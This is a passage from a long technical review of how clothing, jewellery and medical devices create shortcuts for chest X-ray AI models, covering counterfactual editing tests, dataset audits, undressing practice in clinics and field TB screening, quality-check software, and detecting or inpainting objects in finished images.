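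An image-editing model trained on hospital images can learn that chest drains and pneumothorax go together. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an existing text-guided method to remove a pneumothorax, but it also removed the chest drain. If a diagnostic model's score then fell, nobody could tell which removal had caused it. In another example, removing signs of COVID-19 also altered the side markers.

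If people wearing necklaces were mostly healthy in an image editor's training data, the editor might also add a faint haze to the lungs when it removes a necklace from an X-ray. The haze would raise the diagnostic model's disease score, so the model would appear to rely on necklaces even if it had never used them.

RadEdit handles this with two masks. An "edit" mask covers the area to change, such as the pneumothorax, and the program follows the text instruction only there. A "keep" mask covers the drain, and the program restores that area at every step. The rest of the image can shift slightly to avoid a visible seam. Somebody has to draw the masks, and the method assumes that the disease and the object mostly don't overlap.

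The researchers used RadEdit to make 628 images with a drain but no pneumothorax. They tested two classifiers on these images and on real ones.

| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CANDID-PTX, where drains nearly always mean pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on other data, and also to outline the pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

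The second classifier is a useful control because it should also have failed if the edited images were poor. Its 12-point drop could come from faults in the edits, some remaining reliance on drains, or both.

*DeCoDEx* (Fathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) preserves the object without using masks. It starts with an editor that changes an X-ray until a given classifier changes its diagnosis. When the classifier had learned to use medical devices as a shortcut, the editor got a sick patient classified as healthy by deleting the device and leaving the disease. This is already a useful test, because it shows what the classifier responds to. To edit the disease instead, *DeCoDEx* adds an object detector that steers the editor away from changing the object.

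The detector reduced one measure of how much an edit disturbs the object from 0.74 to 0.06 for artificial dots and from 0.20 to 0.07 for real devices. The protection depends on the detector's accuracy, which for devices ranged from 79% to 92% across groups of patients.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of shortcut, in which one disease raises the score for another. It uses an image-editing tool to add a disease to a normal X-ray from a short text description, then checks the model's scores for all other findings. All four models tested gave higher scores for diseases that the tool had not been asked to add. For one model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles.

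RoentMod also shows how to check an image editor. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. They also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the edits meant to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to add other findings. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may be right. Cooke and colleagues warn that edits could contain other changes too subtle for a human to see.

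Some faults in edited images can be measured without radiologists. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer editor that can change a medical-device label without a mask. The researchers check how much an image changes when they ask for no change, and whether it returns to the original when they undo an edit. They also use separate classifiers to check that the requested feature changed and that others, such as age and sex, did not.

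### Checking the data before training

All the tests described so far need a finished model. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines the dataset instead, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026). Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gave the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often photographed a ruler beside the skin, and the two clinics used different cameras, so a model could learn to associate rulers and the type of camera with cancer.

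Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis and H(Y|A) is what remains once the attribute is known. Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. If the disease itself shapes the image, the tool trains separate networks for diseased and healthy people, so that they cannot infer the attribute from the disease. An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut.

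In the invented clinic-and-hospital dataset, H(Y) is 0.769 bits, and knowing whether there is a fastener reduces it by 0.050 bits, or 6.5%. Within either site, the reduction is zero.

On 25,331 skin images, the year of collection and the height and width of the image scored highest on detectability and utility combined. These probably stand in for the camera or clinic. Skin colour was moderately detectable but had a utility of zero, so it offered no shortcut to the diagnosis in that dataset. To test how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark, tied it to the diagnosis about as closely as those attributes were, and reversed the link in the test images. In this deliberate worst case, with a mark that was always visible, the AUROC fell by about 0.2.

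Developers can run an audit early enough to change the data, and they need to run it only once per dataset and diagnosis. But it shows only what a model could learn, not what a given model has learned. Useful medical signs also score high on both measures, so someone with medical knowledge has to interpret the results. Drenkow and colleagues tested the tool on skin images, doctors' notes and intensive-care records, not on X-rays. The main obstacle for clothing and jewellery is that the tool can examine only recorded attributes, so someone would first have to record which X-rays show a necklace, for example.

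### A test for necklaces

The methods above can be combined to test whether a chest X-ray model relies on necklaces, but nobody seems to have run such a test yet.

The sample should contain about 200 X-rays for each of the four cells, preferably from one clinic, with similar ages and numbers of men and women across the cells. Neither the diagnostic model nor the editor should have been trained on these X-rays. Researchers should record whether each necklace is at the throat or over the lungs, and leave out X-rays with other objects nearby.

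Paired edits test whether a model's prediction changes when an object is removed from an X-ray or added to it. To remove a necklace, researchers can outline it and use an editor that can change only the pixels inside the outline. Training the editor on people with the same disease status prevents it from learning to associate necklaces with health. Researchers can then add necklaces to the X-rays without them. On raw detector data, this doesn't need a diffusion model, because attenuation is multiplicative. If a chain lets through 15% of the beam, each pixel under it keeps 15% of its value. This is only approximate for processed images, which make up most public datasets.

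A **control edit** moves the outline used to remove the necklace to a part of the image with no necklace and no known disease, and fills it in the same way. If the test adds a necklace instead, the control adds a faint strip of the same size elsewhere. The control shows how much editing in general changes the model's output. The model may be sensitive to the neck for other reasons, so it also helps to refill the neck in X-rays that never showed a necklace.

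**Change in score.** For each removal, calculate

effect = logit(score after removal) − logit(score after control edit)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale keeps changes near 0 and 1 from looking too small. Suppose a healthy woman's score is 0.10 at first, 0.16 without her necklace and 0.11 after the control edit. The effect is 0.43, which means that removing the necklace multiplied the odds of disease by 1.54 compared with the control. Average the effects with their signs, separately for healthy and diseased people, and count how many diagnoses change.

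If the effects vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting an average effect of 0.1 with 80% power takes

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.1² ≈ 196 pairs

which is why each cell has about 200.

To check the edits, researchers can mix edited and real X-rays and ask radiologists which ones look edited and whether any disease has appeared or vanished. They can also run the same images through a second model, trained on data where necklaces were equally common in sick and healthy people. If its scores change as much as the first model's, the edits are probably at fault, or the necklaces look like disease to both models.

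If removing a necklace from the image consistently raises the disease score, this suggests that the model treats necklaces as a sign of health. A fall could mean either that the necklace resembles disease on the X-ray (mimicry) or that the model has learned to associate necklaces with disease. Adding a chain in different places can help to tell these apart. Mimicry is more likely if the chain raises the score only over the lung. If it raises the score by a similar amount at the throat, the next step is to count how often necklaces appeared on sick and healthy people in the training images.

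## What can be done before the X-ray is taken?

Taking off a button or necklace before the exposure is the surest way to keep it from misleading a model. The object then cannot hide part of the lung or be mistaken for a nodule, and software does not have to estimate what lay underneath. But undressing takes time and requires privacy, and drains and pacemakers still appear in the image. A dress rule that only some patients follow can even create a new shortcut.

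### The steps in order

1. Staff tell the patient what to remove, and name the objects. "Take off anything metal" is a weak instruction, because people forget a necklace they always wear and many buttons are plastic. A message before the appointment can suggest a plain T-shirt and no jewellery.
2. The patient changes into a gown or plain top with no metal and no thick fasteners over the lungs. The cloth itself barely shows.
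3. The technologist looks and asks before positioning the patient. In the standard upright view the patient faces the detector, so a pendant or breast pocket is out of sight once they are in place. At the bedside, this is the moment to move heart-monitor wires off the chest.
4. The technologist checks the preview image. With digital equipment, this can happen before the patient leaves, as Dasegowda, Kalra and colleagues (2023), in *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence*, point out. With film, the patient may have to come back.
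5. If a removable object covers part of the lungs, the technologist takes it off and repeats the X-ray.

Staff seem to reject fairly few X-rays because of removable objects. Dasegowda and colleagues list lockets, zips, coins and watches among the removable causes of poor images. Yet in the Nigerian study they cite, where staff rejected 37% of chest X-rays, artefacts accounted for only 4% of rejections. In the New York audit, objects obscured anatomy on 23% of bedside films. The two hospitals differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that staff often accept an image with an object in it.

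That can be reasonable when the image will be read by a radiologist, who can recognise a zip and disregard it, but a model may not do the same. Repeating only the images with an object over the lungs also leaves images with a bra clip at the edge, where it hides nothing but could still act as a shortcut. The first three steps therefore matter more for preventing shortcuts than the last two.

### Screening in the field

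Undressing is hardest where there is no changing room. Health programmes now take portable X-ray machines, with software that looks for tuberculosis, to villages and mining camps. The main handbook for this work, the UN-hosted Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, advises programmes to choose sites where people wearing "clothing with metallic components, or accessories" can undress in private. The partnership's training slides give the same advice.

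This means teams consider undressing when they choose a site, which is sensible because they can't easily add privacy once a queue has formed. But the wording covers only metal and accessories, so staff could follow it and still leave a patient in a shirt with plastic buttons, the fasteners most likely to look like nodules when they lie over the lung. Programmes could add buttons to the list.

The partnership names privacy as the difficulty, but its case studies suggest that time and staffing are difficulties too. In Nigeria, a team of three (a coordinator, a radiographer and a data clerk) screened an average of 90 people a day with equipment that ran for about seven hours, which is less than five minutes per person. If each person took two minutes to undress and dress, and nobody else could use the machine meanwhile, the day would be three hours longer. A second screened-off area would avoid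 most of the delay, because one person could change while another was being X-rayed, but someone would have to supervise it.

In Pakistan, mobile camps for miners and their communities usually saw 46 to 50 people a day, with a peak of 316. Two community health workers were usually enough for a camp of 200, which leaves little time to check each person for a neck chain. According to other slides from the Stop TB Partnership, the lightest X-ray systems are not ideal for sites expecting around 300 scans a day.

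Repeating an X-ray is also harder in the field. In a Zambian project, the generator could produce at most 30 exposures on one charge, so each repeat left one fewer for other people. The manufacturer has since made it possible to charge the generator during use.

### Gowns and dignity

Custom affects what people will agree to take off, and offering a gown only partly solves this problem. In *Beyond the hospital gown*, Faraj (2026) reviewed 40 publications on patient clothing, including some patents. Poor coverage and open backs consistently embarrassed patients, and Faraj notes that modesty matters particularly in some cultures. In one of the reviewed experiments, patients in gowns felt more dehumanised than patients in their own clothes.

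Most of this evidence concerns hospital care in general, where a patient may wear a gown for days. Wearing one for five minutes presumably matters less, though the embarrassment of undressing remains. A screening programme would most need to know how many people refuse or avoid an examination because of a gown, which Faraj does not report.

Patients' clothing preferences also conflict slightly with what suits an X-ray. According to Faraj, they prefer front or multiple openings to an open back, two-piece garments to a single gown, and snaps to ties. Metal snaps down the front would put a row of bright discs on the image. Plastic snaps would be fainter, but over the lung they could resemble small nodules. A loose top that fastens along the side seam would cover the patient and keep most fasteners away from the lungs, and a plain T-shirt has no fasteners.

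### What a repeat costs, and when undressing may be unnecessary

A repeat frontal chest X-ray adds about 0.02 millisieverts (mSv), based on the dose Schultheiss and colleagues give for one image, or roughly three days of average natural background radiation. USAID and the Stop TB Partnership's *WHO Policy Update on TB Screening for Early Case Finding* describes the radiation risk of a chest X-ray as minimal. If 5% of 1,000 people needed a repeat, their combined extra dose would be about 1 mSv. For most adults, the delay and extra work probably matter more than the dose. Avoiding that dose is still a reason to remove objects before the first X-ray.

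For CT, it is less clear that women need to undress as far as they usually do. *Effect of wearing a brassiere during low-dose chest CT* reports on 87 women in a Czech lung-cancer screening programme who each had one scan with a bra and one without, between a month and two years apart. Of the 87 bras, 69 contained metal.

The average dose, adjusted for body size, was 2.45 milligrays with a bra and 2.52 without, which is not a statistically significant difference. Multiplying another of the study's dose measures by the standard conversion factor for the chest gives about 1 mSv per scan, or 50 times the dose of a frontal X-ray.

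The researchers then measured noise (random variation in brightness) at four heights in each lung. Seven of the eight comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was high in the right lung (p = 0.037), but if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

Three radiologists also compared the scans. At least two of them rated the scan with a bra as better in 26 pairs, similar in 57 and worse in 3. In the remaining pair, all three disagreed. Their overall agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three could see which scan showed a bra, and two knew what the study was testing. The ratings are therefore decent evidence that bras did not seriously harm these images, but poor evidence that bras improved them.

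The study measured images and did not test a model. An underwire that radiologists ignore might still affect a model's output, even if there is little noise in the lungs. The result also does not carry over to ordinary X-rays. CT produces slices, so a clip on the skin appears outside the lung, whereas a single X-ray can show the clip on top of the lung. The researchers did not record the women's comfort either, and they acknowledge that less embarrassment is only an assumption.

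### Automatic checks at the machine

Software could warn the technologist about a poor image while the patient is still in the room. Radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital and their colleagues built five models for this purpose, each to detect one fault. They trained the models on 2,202 X-rays from five sites and tested them on 1,076 others (*Radiologist-Trained AI Model for Identifying Suboptimal Chest-Radiographs*, 2023). In the table, sensitivity is the share of images with the fault that a model detected, and specificity is the share of images without the fault that it passed.

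| Fault | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the chest missing | 78% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Anatomy obscured | 91% | 97% | 0.94 |
| Wrong exposure | 90% | 93% | 0.91 |
| Lungs not fully inflated | 96% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Patient rotated | 92% | 96% | 0.94 |

The second row is probably not the one that matters for clothing, though it looks like it. Dasegowda and colleagues, from the same group, explain that their model for obscured anatomy checks for a chin or arms over the chest, so we can't assume it would detect a necklace.

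Suppose a similar model detected external objects equally well, and 5% of images had one over the lungs. Among 1,000 images, it would catch about 45 of the 50 with an object and raise false alarms on about 28 of the other 950. Nearly four in ten alarms would be wrong, so the technologist should look at the image before repeating the X-ray. Each check takes less than a second, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists develop point-of-care AI for chest X-rays*, so speed would not be an obstacle. However, the published test used existing images, and use at the machine was only a proposal.

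Liu, Carrion and Badawy (2025), in *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs*, trained two networks on 8,000 X-rays from an Australian health service, half of which staff had rejected. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.95, but on only 50 test images. They classify each image only as acceptable or not, without a reason. The examples of rejected images include a necklace, but the paper reports no separate result for such objects.

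The labels came from technologists' decisions, so the networks also learned to accept what technologists tolerate. If staff usually accept a harmless-looking button, the network will probably accept it too, even if the button would mislead a diagnostic model. Software trained to find the objects themselves would suit this purpose better.

*Deep learning-driven multi-view multi-task image quality assessment method* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a CT system that checks, among other things, whether the patient has removed metal jewellery and other objects that could spoil the scan. It uses an object detector to find foreign matter and the bright streaks that metal causes. The detector made no errors, but it was tested on only 12 images. A detector with a true success rate of about 74% would get all 12 right about one time in 40.

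The complete system, which also checks breathing, position and radiation shielding, gave the right overall verdict on 35 of 41 patients. That result is weak evidence of how well it handles jewellery, because objects and streaks account for only 10 of the 80 points a scan can earn, and a scan passes with more than 40. A scan with severe metal streaks could therefore score 70 and pass. The system also ran on finished scans, so it could prompt a repeat but not prevent the first exposure.

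Some evidence suggests that feedback at the machine changes what staff do. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Poggenborg and colleagues, in which technologists got an automatic assessment right after each chest X-ray. The number of images with optimal framing, rotation and breathing rose by 30% in relative terms. The tool did not assess clothing, but removing a necklace that staff had missed should be easier than getting a patient to breathe in more deeply.

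A camera could check for jewellery and fasteners before any exposure. Dasegowda and colleagues describe X-ray units that already use cameras to help position the patient and set the width of the beam. The same cameras might be able to spot a chain or a zip, though not a bra clip under a gown.

### Would a model become more accurate?

None of these studies tested whether undressing, gowns or checks at the machine make a diagnostic model more accurate, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. In Sheffield, perfect undressing could have prevented at most about 8 of the 168 false alarms per 1,000 people without cancer. Undressing would have taken those 1,000 people about 33 hours in total, at two minutes each.

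The gain could be much larger with software like the 2013 tuberculosis system. In the earlier example of that system, 200 of 1,000 healthy people had a visible object, and about 160 of those 200 got a false alarm. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, removing the objects would cut those false alarms to about 73. Before buying gowns, a programme could find out which case it resembles by counting how many of its own false alarms came from X-rays with a visible object.

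Asking patients to undress can also make an existing model perform worse, as in the earlier example of a clinic that starts handing out gowns. The Stop TB Partnership advises programmes to use local data when they choose the threshold score above which a person needs a further test. Programmes should decide what patients may wear before collecting those data, and check the threshold again if that rule changes.

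### Medical devices and uneven rules

Patients can't take off a chest drain, a breathing tube or a pacemaker. These devices also have the best-documented effects on models, so removing all clothing and jewellery still leaves the largest known shortcuts in place. Moving a monitor wire off the lung stops it from hiding disease, but a model can still use any wire left in the picture to detect that the patient is on a monitor. An automatic alarm should therefore distinguish removable objects from devices, or it will prompt repeat X-rays that show the same drain.

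The other limit is that a rule applied unevenly can create the correlation it was meant to remove. This example again uses the invented clinic, where 5% of people have the disease, and the invented hospital, where 40% do, with 1,000 images from each. This time, fasteners appear on 30% of images at both sites, and gowns cut this to 2%. The last column shows how well a model could score on the pooled images by detecting only fasteners.

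| Who wears gowns | Clinic images with a fastener | Hospital images with a fastener | AUROC from fasteners alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Hospital patients only | 30% | 2% | 0.57 |
| Clinic patients only | 2% | 30% | 0.57 |
| Everyone | 2% | 2% | 0.50 |

A fastener becomes a sign of health if only the hospital uses gowns, and a sign of disease if only the clinic does. If both sites reduced visible fasteners to 15% of X-rays, the score would stay at 0.50. A modest rule that every site follows is therefore better for avoiding this shortcut than a strict rule at one site, although the strict rule would do more to prevent fasteners from mimicking or hiding disease.

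The same thing can happen within one hospital. Staff may let frail patients stay dressed, and a cardigan button then becomes a sign of frailty. If a CT screening programme lets women keep their bras on but the hospital's cancer clinic does not, a bra becomes a sign that a woman came for screening, where cancer is less common.

If one hospital's gowns have metal snaps at the shoulder and another's have ties, a model could identify the hospital from the snaps. Hospitals that pool their images could agree on a gown design without metal, and record which dress rule applied to each image so that researchers can check for its effect later.

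## Can the objects be found and removed from the finished image?

Software can find most buttons, necklaces and implants in a finished X-ray, but nobody has shown convincingly that removing them makes a modern neural network more accurate. Erasing objects changed the scores of the 2013 tuberculosis system, but it relied on hand-designed texture measurements. The main experiment on neural networks had only 122 test images, too few to show a modest benefit.

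A detector first finds roughly where an object is, and a second program traces its outline. The developer then discards the image, blacks out the area, or fills it with computer-generated tissue (inpainting). If the detector mistakes a nodule for a button, the later steps can erase the nodule.

### Finding the objects

*Foreign Object Detection in Chest X-rays* (Xue, Candemir and colleagues, 2015) describes a method for finding one kind of external object, the buttons on patients' gowns. The method evens out the brightness of the images, enhances those with low contrast, outlines the lungs and then searches for buttons. The paper compares two ways of searching.

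The circular Hough transform finds circles using the equation (x − a)² + (y − b)² = r². For each edge pixel (x, y), the program adds one to the count for each centre (a, b) and radius r whose circle passes through that pixel. A high count means many edge pixels lie on the same circle, which may be a button. The Viola-Jones algorithm instead slides a window across the image and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, using rules learned from example buttons.

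*A novel approach to remove foreign objects from chest X-ray images* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports results for two methods on a test set containing 505 buttons. The circle method found 85% of the buttons, and 83% of its detections were correct. Viola-Jones found 94%, and 86% of its detections were correct, so it missed about 30 buttons and marked about 77 other things as buttons. Those 77 errors would waste a little time if the detector were only used to warn a technologist. But if the next step were to erase whatever the detector found, any nodules among them would be erased too.

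JF Healthcare's dataset, object-CXR, covers many more kinds of external object. Its 10,000 images come from about 300 township hospitals in China, and 12 radiologists with one to three years' experience marked the objects. The company split the images into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, and organised a public challenge in 2020. Its baseline detector had an AUROC of 0.921 for classifying images by whether they contained an object.

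If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC could find about 76% of the images with objects while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. If 18% of a clinic's films show clothing, the average in Ajlan's Saudi clinics, then in every 1,000 films the detector would catch about 137 of the 180 with clothing and wrongly flag 82 of the rest.

The challenge also scored how well detectors located each object. This score is the average share of objects found when the detector is allowed 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 false marks per image. The baseline scored 0.803. A mark counts as correct if it falls anywhere inside the object's annotated shape, so the score doesn't measure whether software could trace the object accurately enough to erase it.

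JF Healthcare built the dataset so that software could prompt staff to repeat an X-ray, and its labels suit that purpose better than removing objects from the image. The radiologists marked only objects over the lungs and left out medical devices. A detector trained on these labels should rarely flag drains, which staff cannot take out. But it will also learn to ignore a necklace at the throat, which could still act as a shortcut.

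Kufel, Bargieł-Łączek and colleagues (2023), in *Chest X-ray Foreign Objects Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, checked all 112,120 NIH images by hand and marked 1,613 necklaces, along with three kinds of medical device: 7,648 ports, 498 implanted defibrillators and 178 shoulder replacements. Necklaces therefore appear on at most 1.4% of the images, which limits how much they could affect a model trained on that collection.

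Kufel and colleagues trained YOLOv8, a fast network that draws a box around each object. They measured its average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, and where 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.815 overall and 0.79 for necklaces, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how closely its boxes must match the hand-drawn ones. With the loosest requirement, an overlap of at least half the combined area of the two boxes, the necklace score was 0.971. The network evidently finds necklaces well but draws the boxes around them less exactly.

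Every image in the training and validation sets contained at least one of the four objects, so the results don't show how often the network would mark a necklace on an X-ray without any of them. If it wrongly marked one on 1% of the 103,417 NIH images with none of the objects, it would add about 1,030 false necklaces to the 1,613 real ones. The researchers used the validation images both to choose the final version of the network and to score it, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

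A box drawn around an object is a poor guide to what should be erased. Suppose a chain 2 mm wide and 35 cm long hangs in a loop inside a 15 by 12 cm box. The chain covers 7 cm², about 4% of the box. Blacking out the whole box would also hide the tops of both lungs, where tuberculosis often appears.

### Do general-purpose models recognise clothing?

Foundation models are large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. In *Med-AR*, Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared ten such models for images, including two of their own. The rarest label they kept for the CheXpert images was an implanted heart pump. Eight of the ten models recognised it with an AUROC above 0.9, and the best reached 0.989. Foundation models can therefore be good at recognising a distinctive medical device even when examples are scarce.

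Clothing has no comparable label. The nearest is "artifacts", which language models apply inconsistently. Prabhu and colleagues used seven models to extract findings from the same 1,000 radiology reports. At least one model applied "artifacts" to 228 reports, but a majority applied it to only 92. One model, GLM 5.1, often added the label to reports that described tubes or other devices. An image network trained on such labels would partly learn how a language model uses the word, and a low score for "artifacts" would not show that the network cannot detect a zip.

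Radiology reports seldom mention harmless clothing, so someone has to look at the images to train or test a clothing detector, as Kufel and colleagues did for necklaces.

### Mistaking jewellery for text

Software meant to remove other things from an X-ray can erase clothing by accident. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free tool from the AIX-COVNET research collaboration that standardises chest X-rays before training and flags images for a radiologist to check. One of its programs finds written text, including side markers, and fills the area.

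The program removed all the text from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had none. It removed only part of the text from 2.3% and failed completely on 0.4%. On 0.47% of images, it wrongly filled part of the lungs because of jewellery or metallic clothing. The confidence intervals imply a test of about 1,000 images, so this probably affected about five patients. The rate must be higher among patients wearing metal, since most patients presumably wore none.

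The full pipeline took about 17 seconds per image on 100 processors and a graphics card. That is practical for preparing a dataset, though a clinic would need something faster or simpler. Kufel and colleagues' detector, which does much less, processed 250 images a second.

### Discarding images

The simplest way to deal with a detected object is to discard the image. In the invented clinic-and-hospital dataset, discarding every image with a fastener would remove 650 of the 2,000 images, including 600 of the clinic's 1,000. Fasteners could then no longer predict disease in the training set.

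Excluding images with zips from training would leave the link between site and disease in place. A model that identified only the site would score 0.675 on the remaining images, compared with 0.75 before. The model would also have no training examples of healthy people with zips, so it might later mistake a zip for disease. Developers who exclude such images should therefore set the finished software to return no score for them and to prompt for a repeat X-ray or a radiologist's reading.

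### Lung masks and cropping

A lung mask keeps the pixels inside an outline of the lungs and blacks out everything else. It removes side markers and a chain at the throat without having to detect them. It also removes most shirt buttons and central zips, which lie between the lungs.

Masking out everything except the lungs cannot remove objects that appear over them, such as a button on a breast pocket, a bra strap or part of an underwire. These are also the objects most likely to hide disease or look like it. Cropping to a rectangle around the lungs removes even less, since the middle of the chest stays in the picture.

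*Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) supports using lung masks with an estimate that 30% of COVID-19 images show heart-monitor leads, wires, pacemakers or similar features. A mask would only partly remove some of these medical devices, because wires often cross the lungs and the sections over the lungs would stay in the image.

Masks can remove useful information too. A model that detects an enlarged heart needs the heart in the image, and in the earlier masking study a network trained on full images could not detect fluid when given only the lungs. The mask's outline is also a prediction, usually from another network. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) uses a standard outlining network, U-Net, partly because its COVID-19 images did not all have hand-drawn masks. Such a network may leave out diseased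 lung that has turned as white as the chest wall. A metal clip may also make the outline bend inwards, leaving a notch that shows where the clip was.

In *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022) used a network designed to outline badly diseased lungs. They trained a classifier on images from a British national database to detect COVID-19, adding one preparation step at a time. In the table, a front-to-back X-ray is taken with the beam entering the front of the chest, usually because the patient is too ill to stand. Back-to-front is the standard upright view.

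| Images used | Number of images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18,133 | 0.72 |
| Abdominal and side views removed | 16,932 | 0.75 |
| Front-to-back only | 12,023 | 0.81 |
| Back-to-front only | 4,909 | 0.81 |
| Front-to-back, with more contrast, a lung mask and cropping | 12,023 | 0.88 |
| Back-to-front, with more contrast, a lung mask and cropping | 4,909 | 0.82 |

The last step raised the AUROC by 0.07 for the front-to-back images but by only 0.01 for the others. That step combined three changes, so the results don't show how much the mask contributed.

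A higher score here also isn't good evidence that the mask removed a shortcut. The training and test images came from the same database, so removing a shortcut should, if anything, lower the score. The score more likely rose because of better contrast or a closer view of the lungs. Testing the models at hospitals outside the database would have been more informative.

Aslani and colleagues show heat maps in which the unmasked model responded to text in the corners of the images and the masked model to the lungs. But they show only a few examples, and heat maps are unreliable for single images. Also, the masking was aimed at text, and they did not report separately on clothing or jewellery.

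Selby and colleagues provide better evidence that removing text can prevent a shortcut. They trained networks to tell which way the beam had passed through the chest, which staff often write on the image. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text did well whether the researchers had filled in the text area or covered it with a black box. This shortcut was easy to demonstrate because the text can contain the answer, but the result suggests that even crude removal can work when the object lies outside the lungs.

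### Filling the gap

Over the lungs, a black box hides tissue that the model may need and leaves a conspicuous shape. Inpainting replaces the object with something that looks like lung. Le and colleagues used the fast marching method, which works inwards from the edge of the gap. In its simplest form, it gives each missing pixel p a weighted average of the known pixels q around it:

I(p) = Σ w(p,q)·I(q) / Σ w(p,q)

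Here I is brightness, and the weight w is usually larger for nearer pixels. An average cannot be brighter than the brightest pixel in it, so a small nodule entirely within the gap disappears. If part of a nodule shows at the edge, the method may smear it across the gap.

Le and colleagues used CheXphoto, a collection that includes smartphone photographs of chest X-rays. They annotated only objects that overlapped the lungs and classed them by shape (round, sickle-shaped or like an earbud), so the results don't separate external objects from medical devices. Their detector found 70% of the objects, and 76% of its detections were correct. A second network traced each object, and the filled area was then put back into the image.

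On inspection, 428 of 501 images (85%) no longer showed any object. This is surprisingly high for a detector that missed 30% of objects, unless the misses were concentrated in a few images. The inspection did not assess whether the new tissue was accurate.

Le and colleagues tested whether removal helped diagnosis by training three standard networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays. They trained each network on 396 original images and again on inpainted versions, then tested it on 122 other images.

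| Network | Accuracy with original images | Accuracy with inpainted images | Extra images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 43.2% | 46.5% | about 4 |
| ResNet50 | 64.2% | 68.0% | about 5 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 56.1% | 57.0% | about 1 |

These improvements could easily be due to chance, although Le and colleagues call them significant. Even if removal corrected five images and spoiled none, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Training the same network twice can also produce differences of this size.

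Of the 122 test images, 66 were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right 54% of the time. VGG16 did worse than that both before and after inpainting, and EfficientNet-B2 did only slightly better. All three networks improved, which is mildly encouraging, but they were tested on the same images, so their improvements aren't three independent results.

### Diffusion models

Newer methods fill gaps with diffusion models, which can generate realistic texture instead of a smooth average. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies, 18 of which aimed to remove artefacts. Six of the 18 dealt with metal in CT scans, and none used ordinary chest X-rays.

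One study did remove jewellery, but from bone scans. In a bone scan, a camera records radiation from a tracer inside the patient, and jewellery can block some of it. The study used 3,247 images and reported a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30.4 decibels. PSNR compares the filled image with the true one:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE)

where MAX is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared error. A value of 30.4 corresponds to a typical error of 3% of the brightness range, and Mangussi and colleagues note that people generally consider 30 or more to be high quality.

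When the gap is small, an image can have a good PSNR even if the tissue in the gap, the area that matters, is badly wrong. For example, if the error is averaged over the whole image, the jewellery fills 1% of it and all the error lies there, then the typical error inside the gap is 30%.

Mangussi and colleagues also tested ten diffusion models themselves, on brain scans and microscope images of stomach tissue. When they removed scattered pixels at random from the brain scans, one model, DM_Inpainting, had a PSNR of 42.2. When they removed the pixels with the most extreme brightness, its PSNR fell to 20.5, which means its typical error was 12 times as large. The PSNR of the best model, NeuroLIT, fell only from 45.0 to 40.0.

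This suggests that a model may fill in ordinary lung well on X-rays but fail when the gap covers something unusual, such as a nodule. None of the gaps in these tests was shaped like a button or chain. The review recommends evaluation by clinicians because half the studies relied on PSNR and a similar measure of visual likeness.

### Erased nodules and invented lung

Inpainting replaces an object with an estimate of what lies behind it, and the most plausible estimate is usually healthy tissue, even where the object hid disease. Of the 60 studies that Mangussi and colleagues reviewed, 12 use diffusion models to deliberately replace tumours and other abnormalities with healthy-looking tissue. An X-ray with the object removed could therefore give a doctor or a diagnostic model false confidence about the hidden area.

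Inpainting the whole area of a plastic button would also erase any nodule behind it, which is still in the image because the plastic barely weakens the beam. Software working on raw detector data could in principle divide by the button's transmission and keep what lies behind it. The same correction for 2 mm of steel, which passes only 15% of the beam, would leave random noise about 2.6 times as strong relative to the signal as without the steel.

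A detector that mistakes nodules for buttons is even more dangerous. If a removal program had prevented all of the roughly 45 false alarms with technical causes in the Sheffield study but erased 5% of the 92 cancers, it would have hidden four or five cancers. Nothing in the processed image would have shown that they had been erased.

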